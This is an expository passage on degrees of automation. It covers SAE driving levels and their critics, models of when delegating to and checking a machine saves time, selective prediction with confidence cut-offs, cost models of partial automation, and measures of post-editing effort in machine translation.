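### What the number leaves out

Only the last of the five questions concerns the breadth of conditions in which a system can drive. SAE acknowledges that the division of roles and the operational design domain are separate axes, which it merged into one set of levels for simplicity. Airport shuttles have been level 4 for decades because they need no human help on an enclosed course with few surprises. A slow shuttle on a single street can also be level 4, while a system that drives on almost every public road under constant supervision is level 2, although it is much harder to build. Because the level alone is an incomplete description, SAE's remedy is to state the domain with it.

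Each level describes a feature, not the whole car. One car can have level 1 adaptive cruise control and a level 3 system for traffic jams, and the level in use changes when the driver switches between them. This avoids the Defense Science Board's objection to assigning a vehicle one fixed level.

The levels also don't measure how well a system drives. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer intended the system to do. A level 5 system that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to level 4. A prototype taxi with a test driver on board is still level 4 if the company intends the finished product to work without one. In contrast, Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation gives an AI agent a lower level if it needs more help.

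SAE's choice is reasonable because a driver has to know her duties before she sets off, and a level that changed after every failure would be little use to her. But it also gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. A company whose system is nearly good enough for level 3 can call it level 2 and leave the watching to the driver, while a company with a poor system can describe it as a level 4 prototype. Outsiders can read the manual and see whether the car checks that the driver is watching, but from this they can learn only what role the company intended for the system, not whether the system is good enough for it.

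A system's level is separate from its safety. If a supposed level 4 system turns out to need a remote person for some fallbacks, SAE would reclassify it as level 3 but would not call it unsafe for that reason.

### Why the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most

A system steers and controls speed at both level 2 and level 3, but the levels differ in who watches the road. At level 2, the driver has to notice whatever the system misses and correct it immediately, possibly without warning. At level 3, the system watches the road. It also has to recognise when it has failed or is about to leave its domain, and alert the person in time to take over.

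At level 3, SAE requires the person only to be *receptive*, which it compares to hearing a fire alarm without having monitored it. She must respond when the system asks her to take over. She must also respond unprompted to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. SAE does not expect her to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

Suppose a motorway trip takes an hour and the driver has to take over for two minutes of it. At level 2, she spends all 60 minutes driving or supervising. At level 3, she drives for two minutes and can read for the other 58, but she can't sleep or move to the back seat. Level 3 frees most of her attention, and level 4 removes the need to be available. For a taxi company, the step from level 3 to level 4 may be worth more than the step from level 2 to level 3, since the company no longer needs a qualified person ready to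 drive each car.

The same step changes what people can reasonably blame the driver for. SAE's technical roles do not determine legal liability, which depends on each country's law. But when a manufacturer tells a driver she may look away, it makes its system responsible for detecting pedestrians.

The main criticism of level 3 is about the handover back to the person. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help. At 120 km/h, even a ten-second warning gives someone who was reading only about 330 metres to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. Experiments have tested how well drivers manage this.

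It is also unclear what happens if she does not respond. A level 3 system may be able to reach a minimal risk condition when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but SAE doesn't require it to do so everywhere. If it doesn't, the car may just stop in its path. That could be very dangerous on a fast motorway, but much less so in a traffic jam, where the surrounding cars are barely moving. The criticism is serious, but how serious depends on the operational design domain.

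### "Level 2+" and Mobileye's alternative

Carmakers and journalists often use "Level 2+" for level 2 systems with extra abilities, such as hands-free driving or changing lanes to follow a route. SAE rules out fractional levels and qualified ones, such as "partial Level 4", because they make the division of roles ambiguous. Drivers must supervise a "Level 2+" system just as they would any other level 2 system, but a buyer who takes the plus to mean "almost level 3" might stop supervising.

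But people use the label because level 2 is very broad. It includes both a system that keeps to one lane while the driver holds the wheel and one that follows a route across a city while the driver only watches. China's new rules also distinguish between single-lane, multilane and navigation-assisted level 2 systems, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

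In 2023 Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed a different vocabulary that describes a system by whether a person must keep her hands on the wheel, whether she must keep her eyes on the road, and whether there is a driver. These categories correspond approximately to the SAE levels.

| Mobileye's category | What the person does | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on, hands on | Watches the road and holds the wheel | 1 or 2 |
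| Eyes on, hands off | Watches the road | 2 |
| Eyes off, hands off | May look away, but stays in the driver's seat | 3, or 4 for part of a trip |
| No driver | Has no part in the driving | 4 or 5 |

These names are probably more useful to car buyers because they indicate what the driver may do and separate two kinds of level 2. They are less precise about fallback, since "eyes off" could describe a level 3 system, whose user must respond within seconds, or a level 4 system, whose user may sleep. Neither vocabulary specifies where the system works, so buyers would still need to know its domain.

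The names of SAE's own levels caused a similar problem. In 2021, SAE called levels 2 to 5 "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" driving automation, which sound like grades of merit. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes each level by what the person must do. Level 2 is now described as driver support for steering and speed that the driver must continually supervise. Level 4 is described as automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive to mitigate risk. SAE says it made the change to improve understanding, but warns that these descriptions are not the formal definitions.

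The new wording should help, but the levels are still numbered, and many people will go on assuming that Level 4 is better than Level 2. SAE usually answers critics by saying that the levels are descriptive, and that J3016 imposes no requirements and is not a safety standard. That is true of the document, but it is a weaker defence of the levels in practice, because governments now attach duties to them. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) is more favourable. It credits the standard with giving engineers a common vocabulary, which SAE later expanded to cover the human roles in driving automation.

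### China's levels

China has its own classification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. Its levels also run from 0 to 5 and broadly match SAE's. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026) reposted an article from before it took effect, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*, that explains the differences. Level 0 is "emergency assistance" and includes systems that warn the driver or briefly intervene, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation. Level 2 is "combined driver assistance", and only levels 3 to 5 count as "automated driving". A level 3 system also has to reduce the risk itself if the person ignores its request to take over, although according to the article, the standard is vague about some of the required measures.

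China does not appear to have revised these levels in 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, current as of 21 November, still uses the 2021 definitions. China did, however, make the safety standards based on them mandatory, starting in January 2027 for level 2 systems and July 2027 for levels 3 and 4.

### The retreat from level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold level 3 systems that let drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic. In 2026 Mercedes-Benz paused its system, Drive Pilot, and BMW dropped its own, Personal Pilot L3, from the updated 7 Series. Meanwhile, hands-free level 2 systems kept spreading.

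Economics probably explains much of this. A level 3 system is expensive because it has to detect when it is reaching its limits and keep driving until a person responds, and its maker may have to accept more liability. Yet it lets the driver look away only on certain roads and in certain conditions. A level 2 system can work on many more roads because the driver corrects its mistakes. She has to watch all the time, but she may still find level 2 more useful than a level 3 system that is rarely available.

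Level 2 is especially common in China. The penetration of combined driver assistance in passenger vehicles is 70.5%, according to industry ministry figures reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. That figure covers all level 2 systems, so it doesn't show how many of the cars allow hands-free driving.

Level 3 has more official support in China than the German companies' decisions might suggest. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that China has conditionally approved two level 3 models. In a September 2026 plan, the government also set a goal of large-scale use of cars with automated driving functions by 2030.

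## Models that treat automation as a continuous quantity

SAE's levels change only in whole steps. To estimate how much automation is worth having, economists and computer scientists also use models in which it can vary continuously.

### When trying the machine first saves time

The earlier model of checking also gives a rule for when to let the machine try a task first. Suppose that a person needs $m$ minutes to do the task by hand and $c$ minutes to instruct the machine and check its output, and let $p$ now be the probability that the output is acceptable. If she redoes the failures herself, trying the machine saves effort on average if

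$$c + (1-p)m < m, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{m}$$

With $c = 15$ and $m = 60$, the machine has to succeed on more than 25% of attempts to save her time. At 40% she spends 51 minutes on average and saves 9, while at 20% she spends 63 and loses 3. A machine that usually fails can therefore be worth trying if checking is quick. But even a perfect machine leaves her with 15 minutes of work, so she can never be more than four times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

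The rule assumes that she redoes every failure from scratch. If she could repair a bad draft in 30 minutes, even a machine that always failed would save her time, since 15 plus 30 is less than 60. She could also ask the machine to try again, as experts do in one of the scenarios in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. If every attempt had the same 40% chance of success, repeating until one worked would take 37.5 minutes on average. In practice, the machine is more likely to fail at a task it has already failed once.

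The rule also assumes that she catches every error, which is less realistic. Lijo suggests reporting how long a missed error would have to take to deal with later before the tool stopped being worthwhile. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but leads to three extra missed errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if a missed error takes less than $18/0.03 = 600$ minutes to deal with.

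How long to check is a continuous choice too. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability $q$, and that finding the error takes $k$ minutes on average. In Lijo's model, the probability that an error is still there after $V$ minutes of checking is $qe^{-V/k}$. If a missed error costs $L$ minutes later and repairing it now costs $R$, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

$$qe^{-V/k} \cdot \frac{L-R}{k} > 1$$

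She should therefore stop checking once the probability of a remaining error has fallen to $k/(L-R)$. With Lijo's example values of $k = 5$, $R = 10$ and $L = 600$, that is about 0.85%. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, she should check for about 16 minutes, and if it is wrong 2% of the time, for about 4 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of finished drafts contain an error. A better machine makes her faster, but it doesn't make her finished work more accurate until the machine's error rate is below 0.85%. At that point she should stop checking. To be 95% confident that the machine has reached that point, she would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

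This model describes somebody who knows the machine's error rate and responds to it perfectly. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked more when told that drafts were less reliable, but it switched between checking everything and checking nothing instead of adjusting gradually. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when told the true rate.

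*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explains why sudden switches may be normal. In its model, a worker chooses how often to delegate to the machine and how carefully to check its work. If delegating one task benefits her, delegating every similar task benefits her too, so she delegates all of them or none. The break-even rule also produces sudden switches. With a threshold of 25%, she should do everything by hand if $p$ is 24% and try the machine every time if it is 26%. A small improvement in the machine, or in her ability to check it, can therefore change her whole way of working. Even if she misjudges nothing, she may delegate more than her employer would like if a missed error harms the employer more than it harms her.

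### Sorting cases by confidence

Tasks are rarely all equally hard, so a person can often do better than delegating all or none of them. If the machine reports how confident it is in each answer, it can keep the cases above a cut-off and pass the rest to people. Computer scientists call this the *reject option*, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow, or *selective prediction*. They describe the result with two numbers. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases that the machine decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. If it gets $C$ cases right and $E$ wrong out of $N$, then, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026),

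$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

Suppose a law firm has to sort 1,000 documents into relevant and irrelevant, and a person needs three minutes for each. The numbers below are invented.

| Confidence cut-off | Machine decides | Machine's errors | Error rate | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 30 hours |
| 95% | 600 | 8 | 1.3% | 20 hours |
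| 80% | 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 10 hours |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 hours |

Moving the cut-off in small steps would trace a curve of coverage against error, and the firm can choose any point on it without changing the machine. If every document takes people the same time, the automation share equals the coverage. The share is lower if the documents that are hard for the machine also take people longer, as with the hard X-rays in Ng's example.

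The best cut-off depends on how long an error takes to fix. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 95% saves ten hours and adds six errors, or 100 minutes per error. Lowering it to 80% saves another ten hours but adds 22 errors, or only 27 minutes per error. If an error takes an hour to fix, the firm should stop at 95%. A general rule gives the same answer. The machine should decide a case when the expected time spent fixing its error is less than the three minutes a person would take to decide, which means when its confidence is above $1 - 3/60$, or 95%.

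That calculation assumes that people make no mistakes. The machine gets 70 of the 200 documents below the 80% cut-off wrong. If people would get 80 of the 200 wrong, giving them the documents takes ten hours of their time and makes the results worse. *Learning to defer* methods also estimate how well a person would do, and pass her a case only when she is likely to do better than the machine. Huang and colleagues object that these methods typically treat people's accuracy and effort as fixed, although a person may check less carefully once a machine handles most of the task.

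The curve depends only on how well the machine ranks its answers. If the machine overstated its confidence in every answer but kept the answers in the same order, the curve would not change. However, a cut-off of 95% would let through more errors than the firm expected. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a method that does not rely on the stated confidence being accurate. The method tests possible cut-offs on a sample with known answers, calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each, and picks the loosest cut-off whose limit meets the target. In a small sample, this limit can be well above the observed error rate. If 300 sampled documents above a cut-off contain four errors, the observed rate is 1.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be 3%. The method's guarantee does not hold if later documents differ from the sample.

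Good confidence scores are harder to obtain from language models. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), one reason is that these models spread probability over many possible completions. Even when a model assigns most of its probability to one answer, that probability may be divided between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured how much the choice of score matters. It compared scores including the average likelihood that the model gave to the words of its answer and the model's own check of its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-checking reduced the error rate of Qwen-7B, a small model, from 37% to 27% at 80% coverage. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using self-checking but only 1% using average likelihood.

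The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions. Self-checking reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 44% to 40%, while adding up the likelihoods instead of averaging them gave 37.5%. The models in this test are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these error rates are of little use for judging current systems. But the difference between the two question sets is a good reason for a firm to measure the curve on its own documents.

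### Paying for a more accurate machine

A firm can also pay for a more accurate machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much accuracy the firm should buy. It applies the model to computer vision, which covers work such as inspecting parts or reading scans.

Suppose that a task requires $Y$ decisions, each of which takes a worker $\tau$ hours at an hourly wage $w$. Without AI, the task costs $w\tau Y$. A fraction $\delta$ of the work is visual, and the AI cannot help with the rest. If the firm uses an AI system of accuracy $A$, the task costs

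$$\left[\delta\,(1 - r(A)) + (1-\delta)\right] w\tau Y + \kappa(A, Y)$$

Here $r(A)$ is the fraction of the visual labour that the system saves, and $\kappa(A,Y)$ is the cost of building and running the system. If a fraction $\delta$ of the labour is visual, total labour falls by a fraction $\delta r$, which is the automation share. Li and colleagues use "full automation" for $r = 1$, which covers only the visual labour. If 80% of a vehicle inspection is visual, the driver still does the other 20%.

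The cost of the system has four parts:

$$\kappa = c_F + c_D D + c_T M T + c_I I$$

The firm pays for engineers (a fixed cost), $D$ training examples, training a model of size $M$ for $T$ steps, and the computing $I$ needed to run it. It chooses the cheapest combination that reaches the accuracy it wants.

Accuracy becomes steadily more expensive because of diminishing returns. Li and colleagues measure the system's remaining uncertainty by its *cross-entropy loss* $\tilde H_{AI}$, which is lower when the system gives more probability to the right answer, and model it as

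$$\tilde H_{AI} = e^{k}\left(\frac{\alpha}{D^{x}} + \frac{\beta}{T^{y}} + \frac{\sigma}{M^{z}} + G\right)$$

The other symbols are constants, which they estimated by training an image model in 80 configurations of data, model size and number of categories. For a choice between two categories, $y$ is about 0.4, so halving the part of the loss that depends on training takes between five and six times as many steps. Halving it again multiplies the number of steps by the same factor.

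### From accuracy to labour saved

To convert accuracy into working time, Li and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of how much uncertainty a person has to resolve. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_l$, the entropy of the task is

$$H_{task} = -\sum_l p_l \ln p_l$$

Let $\tilde H_{req}$ be the uncertainty that remains when a typical worker finishes the task, which need not be zero because workers make mistakes. The fraction of visual labour saved is the fraction of the necessary reduction in uncertainty that the machine achieves:

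$$r = \min\left(\frac{H_{task} - \tilde H_{AI}}{H_{task} - \tilde H_{req}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a scan could show any of ten equally likely conditions, so that $H_{task} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The system narrows these to two that are equally likely, which leaves $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the radiologist has to end up certain, the system has done $(2.30 - 0.69)/2.30$, or 70%, of the work.

The main support for this step is the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from the 1950s that people's reaction times in choice tasks rise linearly with entropy. Li and colleagues also cite studies of reading and of two-way choices. A radiologist's work is very different from those tasks. She still has to open the scan and look at it, and telling two similar conditions apart may take her longer than ruling out eight obvious ones. The formula also omits the time she spends checking the system's shortlist, even though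 the break-even rule depends on that time. It therefore probably overstates the time that partial automation saves.

### Three outcomes

Each unit of uncertainty the system removes saves the same amount of labour but costs more to remove than the last. The firm should keep improving the system as long as the next improvement saves more than it costs. Full automation is best if that is still true when the system reaches the accuracy of a typical worker, and partial automation is best if improvements stop being worthwhile before then. If the total cost exceeds the total saving at every level of accuracy, the firm should not automate.

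The invented example below shows all three outcomes. The same system would replace $2 million of labour at a small firm, $10 million at a large one, or $200 million if twenty large firms shared it. Each AI cost includes $3.5 million for engineering, and running costs are negligible.

| Visual labour saved | AI cost ($m) | Small firm's net gain ($m) | Large firm's net gain ($m) | Twenty large firms' net gain ($m) |
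|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | −2.9 | 3.5 | 155.5 |
| 90% | 5.0 | −3.2 | **4.0** | 175.0 |
| 95% | 6.0 | −4.1 | 3.5 | 184.0 |
| 100% | 9.5 | −7.5 | 0.5 | **190.5** |

The small firm should not automate. The large firm would save money by automating fully, but it would save the most by stopping at 90%. The twenty firms together should automate fully, because the last 5% costs the same $3.5 million but saves them $10 million in labour.

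### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people about typical error rates and working time. The respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, were members of an online survey panel who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions and categories each task involved and how much of the task was visual, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

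If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for work that computer vision could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In a talk reported in Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, Fleming, one of the paper's authors, went further and said that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks".

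The paper's results don't support such a broad claim. At firm level, no automation is best for 89.2% of pay, and partial automation is the main form of automation for the rest. If one system could serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, automation would be worthwhile for 99.6% of pay, with full automation accounting for 95.8% and partial automation for only 3.8%.

Li and colleagues regard economy-wide sharing as an upper limit, and many firms' tasks may be too specific for a shared system. But they consider sharing within an industry realistic in the near term, and sharing within even a narrow industry group raises the worthwhile share to 96.7%. Where partial automation is the best choice at that scale, the system saves an average of 93% of the visual labour.

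The results also depend on prices. The fixed engineering cost of about $3.5 million over five years comes from a single IBM project, which built a forecasting system rather than a vision system. Cheaper engineering would mostly lead firms that now automate nothing to start automating, and might well increase partial automation. In the table, cutting the engineering cost to $0.5 million would make automation worthwhile for the small firm, but only up to 80%. Cheaper data and training would instead push firms towards full automation. If those costs fell by 90%, the large firm would do best to automate fully.

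The model assumes that computing prices fall by a factor of 1.22 each year while a system is in use, but it does not calculate how the best choice would change for firms that decide in later years. It therefore can't show that partial automation will last. The rising cost of accuracy is not enough to guarantee this either, because a system only has to match a typical worker, who makes mistakes, and a firm may reach that level before further accuracy becomes too expensive.

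Partial automation seems likely to last longest for complex tasks. At the industry-group scale, the model automates 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it fully, because they mostly sort images into a few categories. It automates about 6% of zoologists' working time, all of it partially, because their tasks involve about 250 categories.

Even with economy-wide sharing, the total is less than 4% of all US labour pay, because most work is not visual. Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to language models but haven't tested this. A firm that pays per use for a general language model already shares the model's development costs with millions of other users, so the economy-wide result is more relevant than the firm-level one. But a translation or a legal brief has no fixed list of possible answers from which to calculate the entropy, so measuring how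 much labour a language model saves requires timing people as they use it.

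## Measuring human effort in machine translation

For decades, translation researchers have timed people who work with machines. Even before that, they argued about how much of the work people should keep, and from early on they linked machine autonomy to output quality.

### The case for a post-editor

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation at the end of 1958. Six years earlier, he had probably been the only person who spent more than half his working time on it. Many of the newcomers were aiming at *fully automatic high-quality translation*, in which a machine works without human help and produces text as good as an experienced translator's, but he thought they would never achieve it.

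The argument in Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* depends on one sentence. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." French has different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator has to choose between them. Any reader picks the playpen at once because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but no dictionary of the time contained that fact. When colleagues suggested giving the machine such facts, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia and the ability to draw inferences from it. For example, someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five.

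Today's language models translate the sentence correctly, so he was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning. But his practical conclusion requires only that such sentences sometimes occur. He conceded that whole articles might contain none, but argued that a service promising human quality still needs a person to correct the output, not just polish it.

Even that goes too far by his own standard. By high quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. If a machine's mistakes became as rare and as mild as hers, a client would have no more reason to pay for a check of the machine's work than for a check of hers. (Many clients pay for both, as in Terribile's data.)

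Bar-Hillel saw two possible compromises for a practical system. One was to accept lower quality, which he thought was fine in many situations. The other was to keep a person in the process and look for the best point on a "continuum of possible divisions of labor" between the machine and the post-editor. He expected that point to move towards less human work as computing became cheaper, but saw no good reason to think that the human work would reach zero.

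He also warned against a third approach, building a machine that always produces one smooth sentence and is right about 95% of the time, because readers would have few clues about which sentences were wrong. He preferred rough output that showed the post-editor several possible meanings whenever the machine could not resolve an ambiguity. Modern systems mostly take the third approach.

### A spectrum with quality at one end

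The best-known scale of automation in machine translation comes from a 1992 textbook by Hutchins and Somers. *What motor vehicles and translation machines have in common* (Christensen, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2022) describes its four modes.

| Mode | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Human translation | A person translates without technical aids |
| Machine-aided human translation | A person translates, and software offers help such as matching sentences from earlier jobs |
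| Human-aided machine translation | The machine translates, and a person prepares the text or corrects the result |
| Fully automated high-quality translation | The machine translates alone, as well as a person would |

The first three modes describe only the division of work, but the last also requires a good result. A clumsy phone translation of a menu therefore has no obvious place on the spectrum, because it is fully automatic but low in quality. SAE avoided this problem by leaving performance out of its driving levels. So did the *Two-page One-sheet Spec-oriented Description of Spectrum v4b* (2016), a five-point scale for translation that has unedited machine output at one end, regardless of quality. That makes it a cleaner measure of autonomy, but a client can't tell from it whether the text is usable.

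Critics of the 1992 spectrum mostly object to its middle. Translation software now shows translators sentences from earlier human translations alongside machine suggestions, and developers train the machine on translators' past work. Christensen and colleagues accept the criticism and propose six levels modelled on SAE's. They also describe Vieira's 2019 alternative, which ranks kinds of post-editing by how much control the editor has. At one end, software corrects the machine's draft automatically. In the middle, an editor revises a finished draft. At the other end, the machine makes suggestions as the editor types and learns from the editor's changes.

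A translation process can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control, as a car with anti-lock brakes does. A single scale from human control to automation can't represent this combination, which the translation scholar O'Brien considers both feasible and desirable, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). For instance, a translator might accept nine out of ten suggestions and still have the final say on every word.

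### Time, keystrokes and thought

None of these scales measures how hard the post-editor works. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds, and researchers still use these categories.

*Temporal effort* is the time the translator spends. Editing software measures it by recording when she opens and leaves each sentence. *Technical effort* is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text, which a program can record as keystrokes and mouse clicks. *Cognitive effort* is the thinking needed to notice an error and decide how to fix it. Researchers can't record thinking directly, so they infer it from pauses in typing or from eye movements, such as how long she looks at a word and how often she goes back to the original. Krings asked his translators to think aloud, which gives researchers more information than pauses do but may also slow the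 translator down.

All of these records need interpretation. A forty-second pause could be due to a difficult sentence or a phone call, and an eye tracker can't distinguish confusion from interest.

The three kinds of effort can also differ greatly for a single error. In Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, the medical translator Carol Bereuter describes seeing an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Correcting the error takes a few keystrokes and a couple of seconds. But to find it, she has to compare every dose with the original, and most of that work is spent on doses that turn out to be right.

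### Counting edits

Technical effort is the cheapest kind to estimate, because a computer can compare two texts without watching anybody work. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined a measure called TER (translation edit rate). It compares the machine's output with one or more *references*, which are human translations of the same sentence:

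$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{fewest edits that turn the output into a reference}}{\text{average length of the references}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words to another place. Every edit has the same weight, and punctuation marks count as words.

Suppose the reference is "Patients with kidney disease should not take this medicine without asking a doctor about the risks of long treatment." It has 20 tokens, counting the full stop. The machine writes "Patients with renal illness should not take this drug without asking a physician about the risks of long treatment." Four words differ, so TER is 4/20, or 0.20, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

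The human-targeted version, HTER, is meant to fix this. An editor changes the machine's output only enough to make it fluent and give it the right meaning, and her version replaces the reference when the edits are counted. She would leave this sentence alone, so its HTER is zero. If the client insisted on plain words, she would have to make all four changes, and the score would return to 0.20.

Now suppose the machine's only error is leaving out "not", so the sentence tells people with kidney disease to take the medicine without asking a doctor. One insertion repairs it, so both TER and HTER are 1/20, or 0.05. This dangerous sentence therefore scores four times better than one that only used the wrong synonyms.

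Snover and colleagues tested TER and HTER on 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. Four native English speakers edited the output, using existing human translations as a guide to the meaning. TER averaged 49.6 edits per 100 words and HTER 33.5, so about a third of the apparent errors were different ways of saying the same thing. HTER also matched people's ratings of quality better than BLEU, then the most widely used automatic score.

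HTER is less convincing as a measure of work. The editors in that study had learned which edits the formula counts and tried to make as few as possible, taking three to seven minutes per sentence. A translator with a deadline might delete a bad sentence and retype it in thirty seconds, which would be faster but score worse. HTER also compares only the first and last versions, so it misses anything the translator typed and then removed. It can also be gamed, and the study kept the original references in the denominator because "crafty annotators" could otherwise have lowered their scores by writing longer sentences.

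Very low edit counts were possible long before language models, if the subject was narrow enough. Boitet (1997) reports that the METEO system's translations of Canadian weather forecasts needed only three text-processor operations per 100 words.

### What counts as finished

How much editing a draft needs depends on what the client will accept. ISO 18587, the 2017 international standard for post-editing, distinguishes two targets, neither of them numerical. *Light post-editing* aims only for a text that people can understand, while *full post-editing* aims for one comparable to a human translation.

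In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a reviewer marks each error in a translation, records its type, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and rates its severity. A common set of weights gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The reviewer divides the total by the length of the text, and the client decides how many points are acceptable. Under these weights, a missing "not" would probably add 25 points and an awkward phrase 1 point, although each might take one edit to fix.

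An invented example shows how much the target matters. A 500-word machine draft contains one reversed instruction (critical), three wrong terms that readers would still understand (major) and twelve awkward phrases (minor). Comparing the draft with the original takes 10 minutes. Fixing the instruction takes 1 minute, each term 2 minutes and each phrase 30 seconds.

| Target | What the editor has to repair | Total time (min) |
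|---|---|---|
| Light post-editing | The instruction | 11 |
| At most 10 MQM points per 1,000 words | The instruction, the terms and seven phrases | 20.5 |
| Full post-editing | Everything | 23 |

In practice, an editor repairs what she notices rather than leaving exactly five awkward phrases, and a reviewer scores a sample afterwards. But the effort still doubles across the three rows, even though the draft is identical. Every row also includes the same 10 minutes of checking, and an editor who skipped them because the job was "light" could easily miss the reversed instruction.

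*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, by the Rome-based translation company Translated, reports around 50 errors per 1,000 words in raw machine output, about 10 after a top translator has edited it, and about 5 after a second professional has reviewed it. A client therefore needs the second person only if 10 errors per 1,000 words are too many. The second person removes only about 5 errors per 1,000 words, compared with about 40 for the first, and so probably spends far more time on each.

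### Experiments with post-editors

In 2010 Plitt and Masselot published the results of a two-day test at the software company Autodesk. Twelve professionals translated the company's texts from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, partly from scratch and partly by editing machine drafts, while software recorded the time they spent on each sentence. With the drafts, they translated 74% more text per hour on average, or took 43% less time for the same amount of text. All of them were faster with the drafts, though some gained much more than others.

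Typing time fell by 70%, but pauses fell by only 31%. Given the 43% overall saving, typing must have taken roughly 30% of the working time without a draft and 16% with one. Translators working from a draft spent most of their time reading and thinking. Counting only keystrokes would have greatly overestimated the saving.

Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning published a more tightly controlled experiment in 2013. They recruited 16 translators for each of three languages, Arabic, French and German, and each translator worked both with and without machine drafts. Post-editing took less time in all three languages and, to the researchers' surprise, also improved quality. That matters for the automation share because the translators didn't save time by doing worse work.

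Both experiments used systems much weaker than today's language models. Merali's 2024 trial did test language models and had a comparison group without one, but some of the largest recent studies have no such group. One of them comes from the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with the help of AI. According to Realtid, its founder, John Zimmerman, analysed 119 articles in ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours of work. People changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three out of four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

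That is about nine hours per article, even though almost three-quarters of the AI's text was left unchanged. Nobody can say how much time the AI saved without knowing how long the same articles would have taken unaided. The study is more informative about checking. If only one error in eighteen or so changes the meaning, most of an editor's repairs fix less serious problems, and the errors that do change the meaning are no easier to find.

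Bereuter told the BBC that AI translations now sound so natural that their errors are much harder to spot, which is what Bar-Hillel feared about smooth output. This is only one professional's experience, but if she is right, translators working from better drafts type less per page but need more attention to find each remaining error.

### Seconds per word

The longest record of temporal effort comes from Translated, which has tracked *Time to Edit* since 2011. This is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in the original. The company prefers it to counting edits because a single wrong character can take a long time to understand and fix.

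The Next Web (2023) reported that the average time translators need to check machine translation fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, in nearly a straight line. Translators need about 1 second per word to check a colleague's work. If the trend continued, checking machine translation would take no longer than that by about 2028, a point that the company Translated calls the "singularity" in translation. Translated's *The speed of progress towards singularity in AI* gave a similar forecast of about six years.

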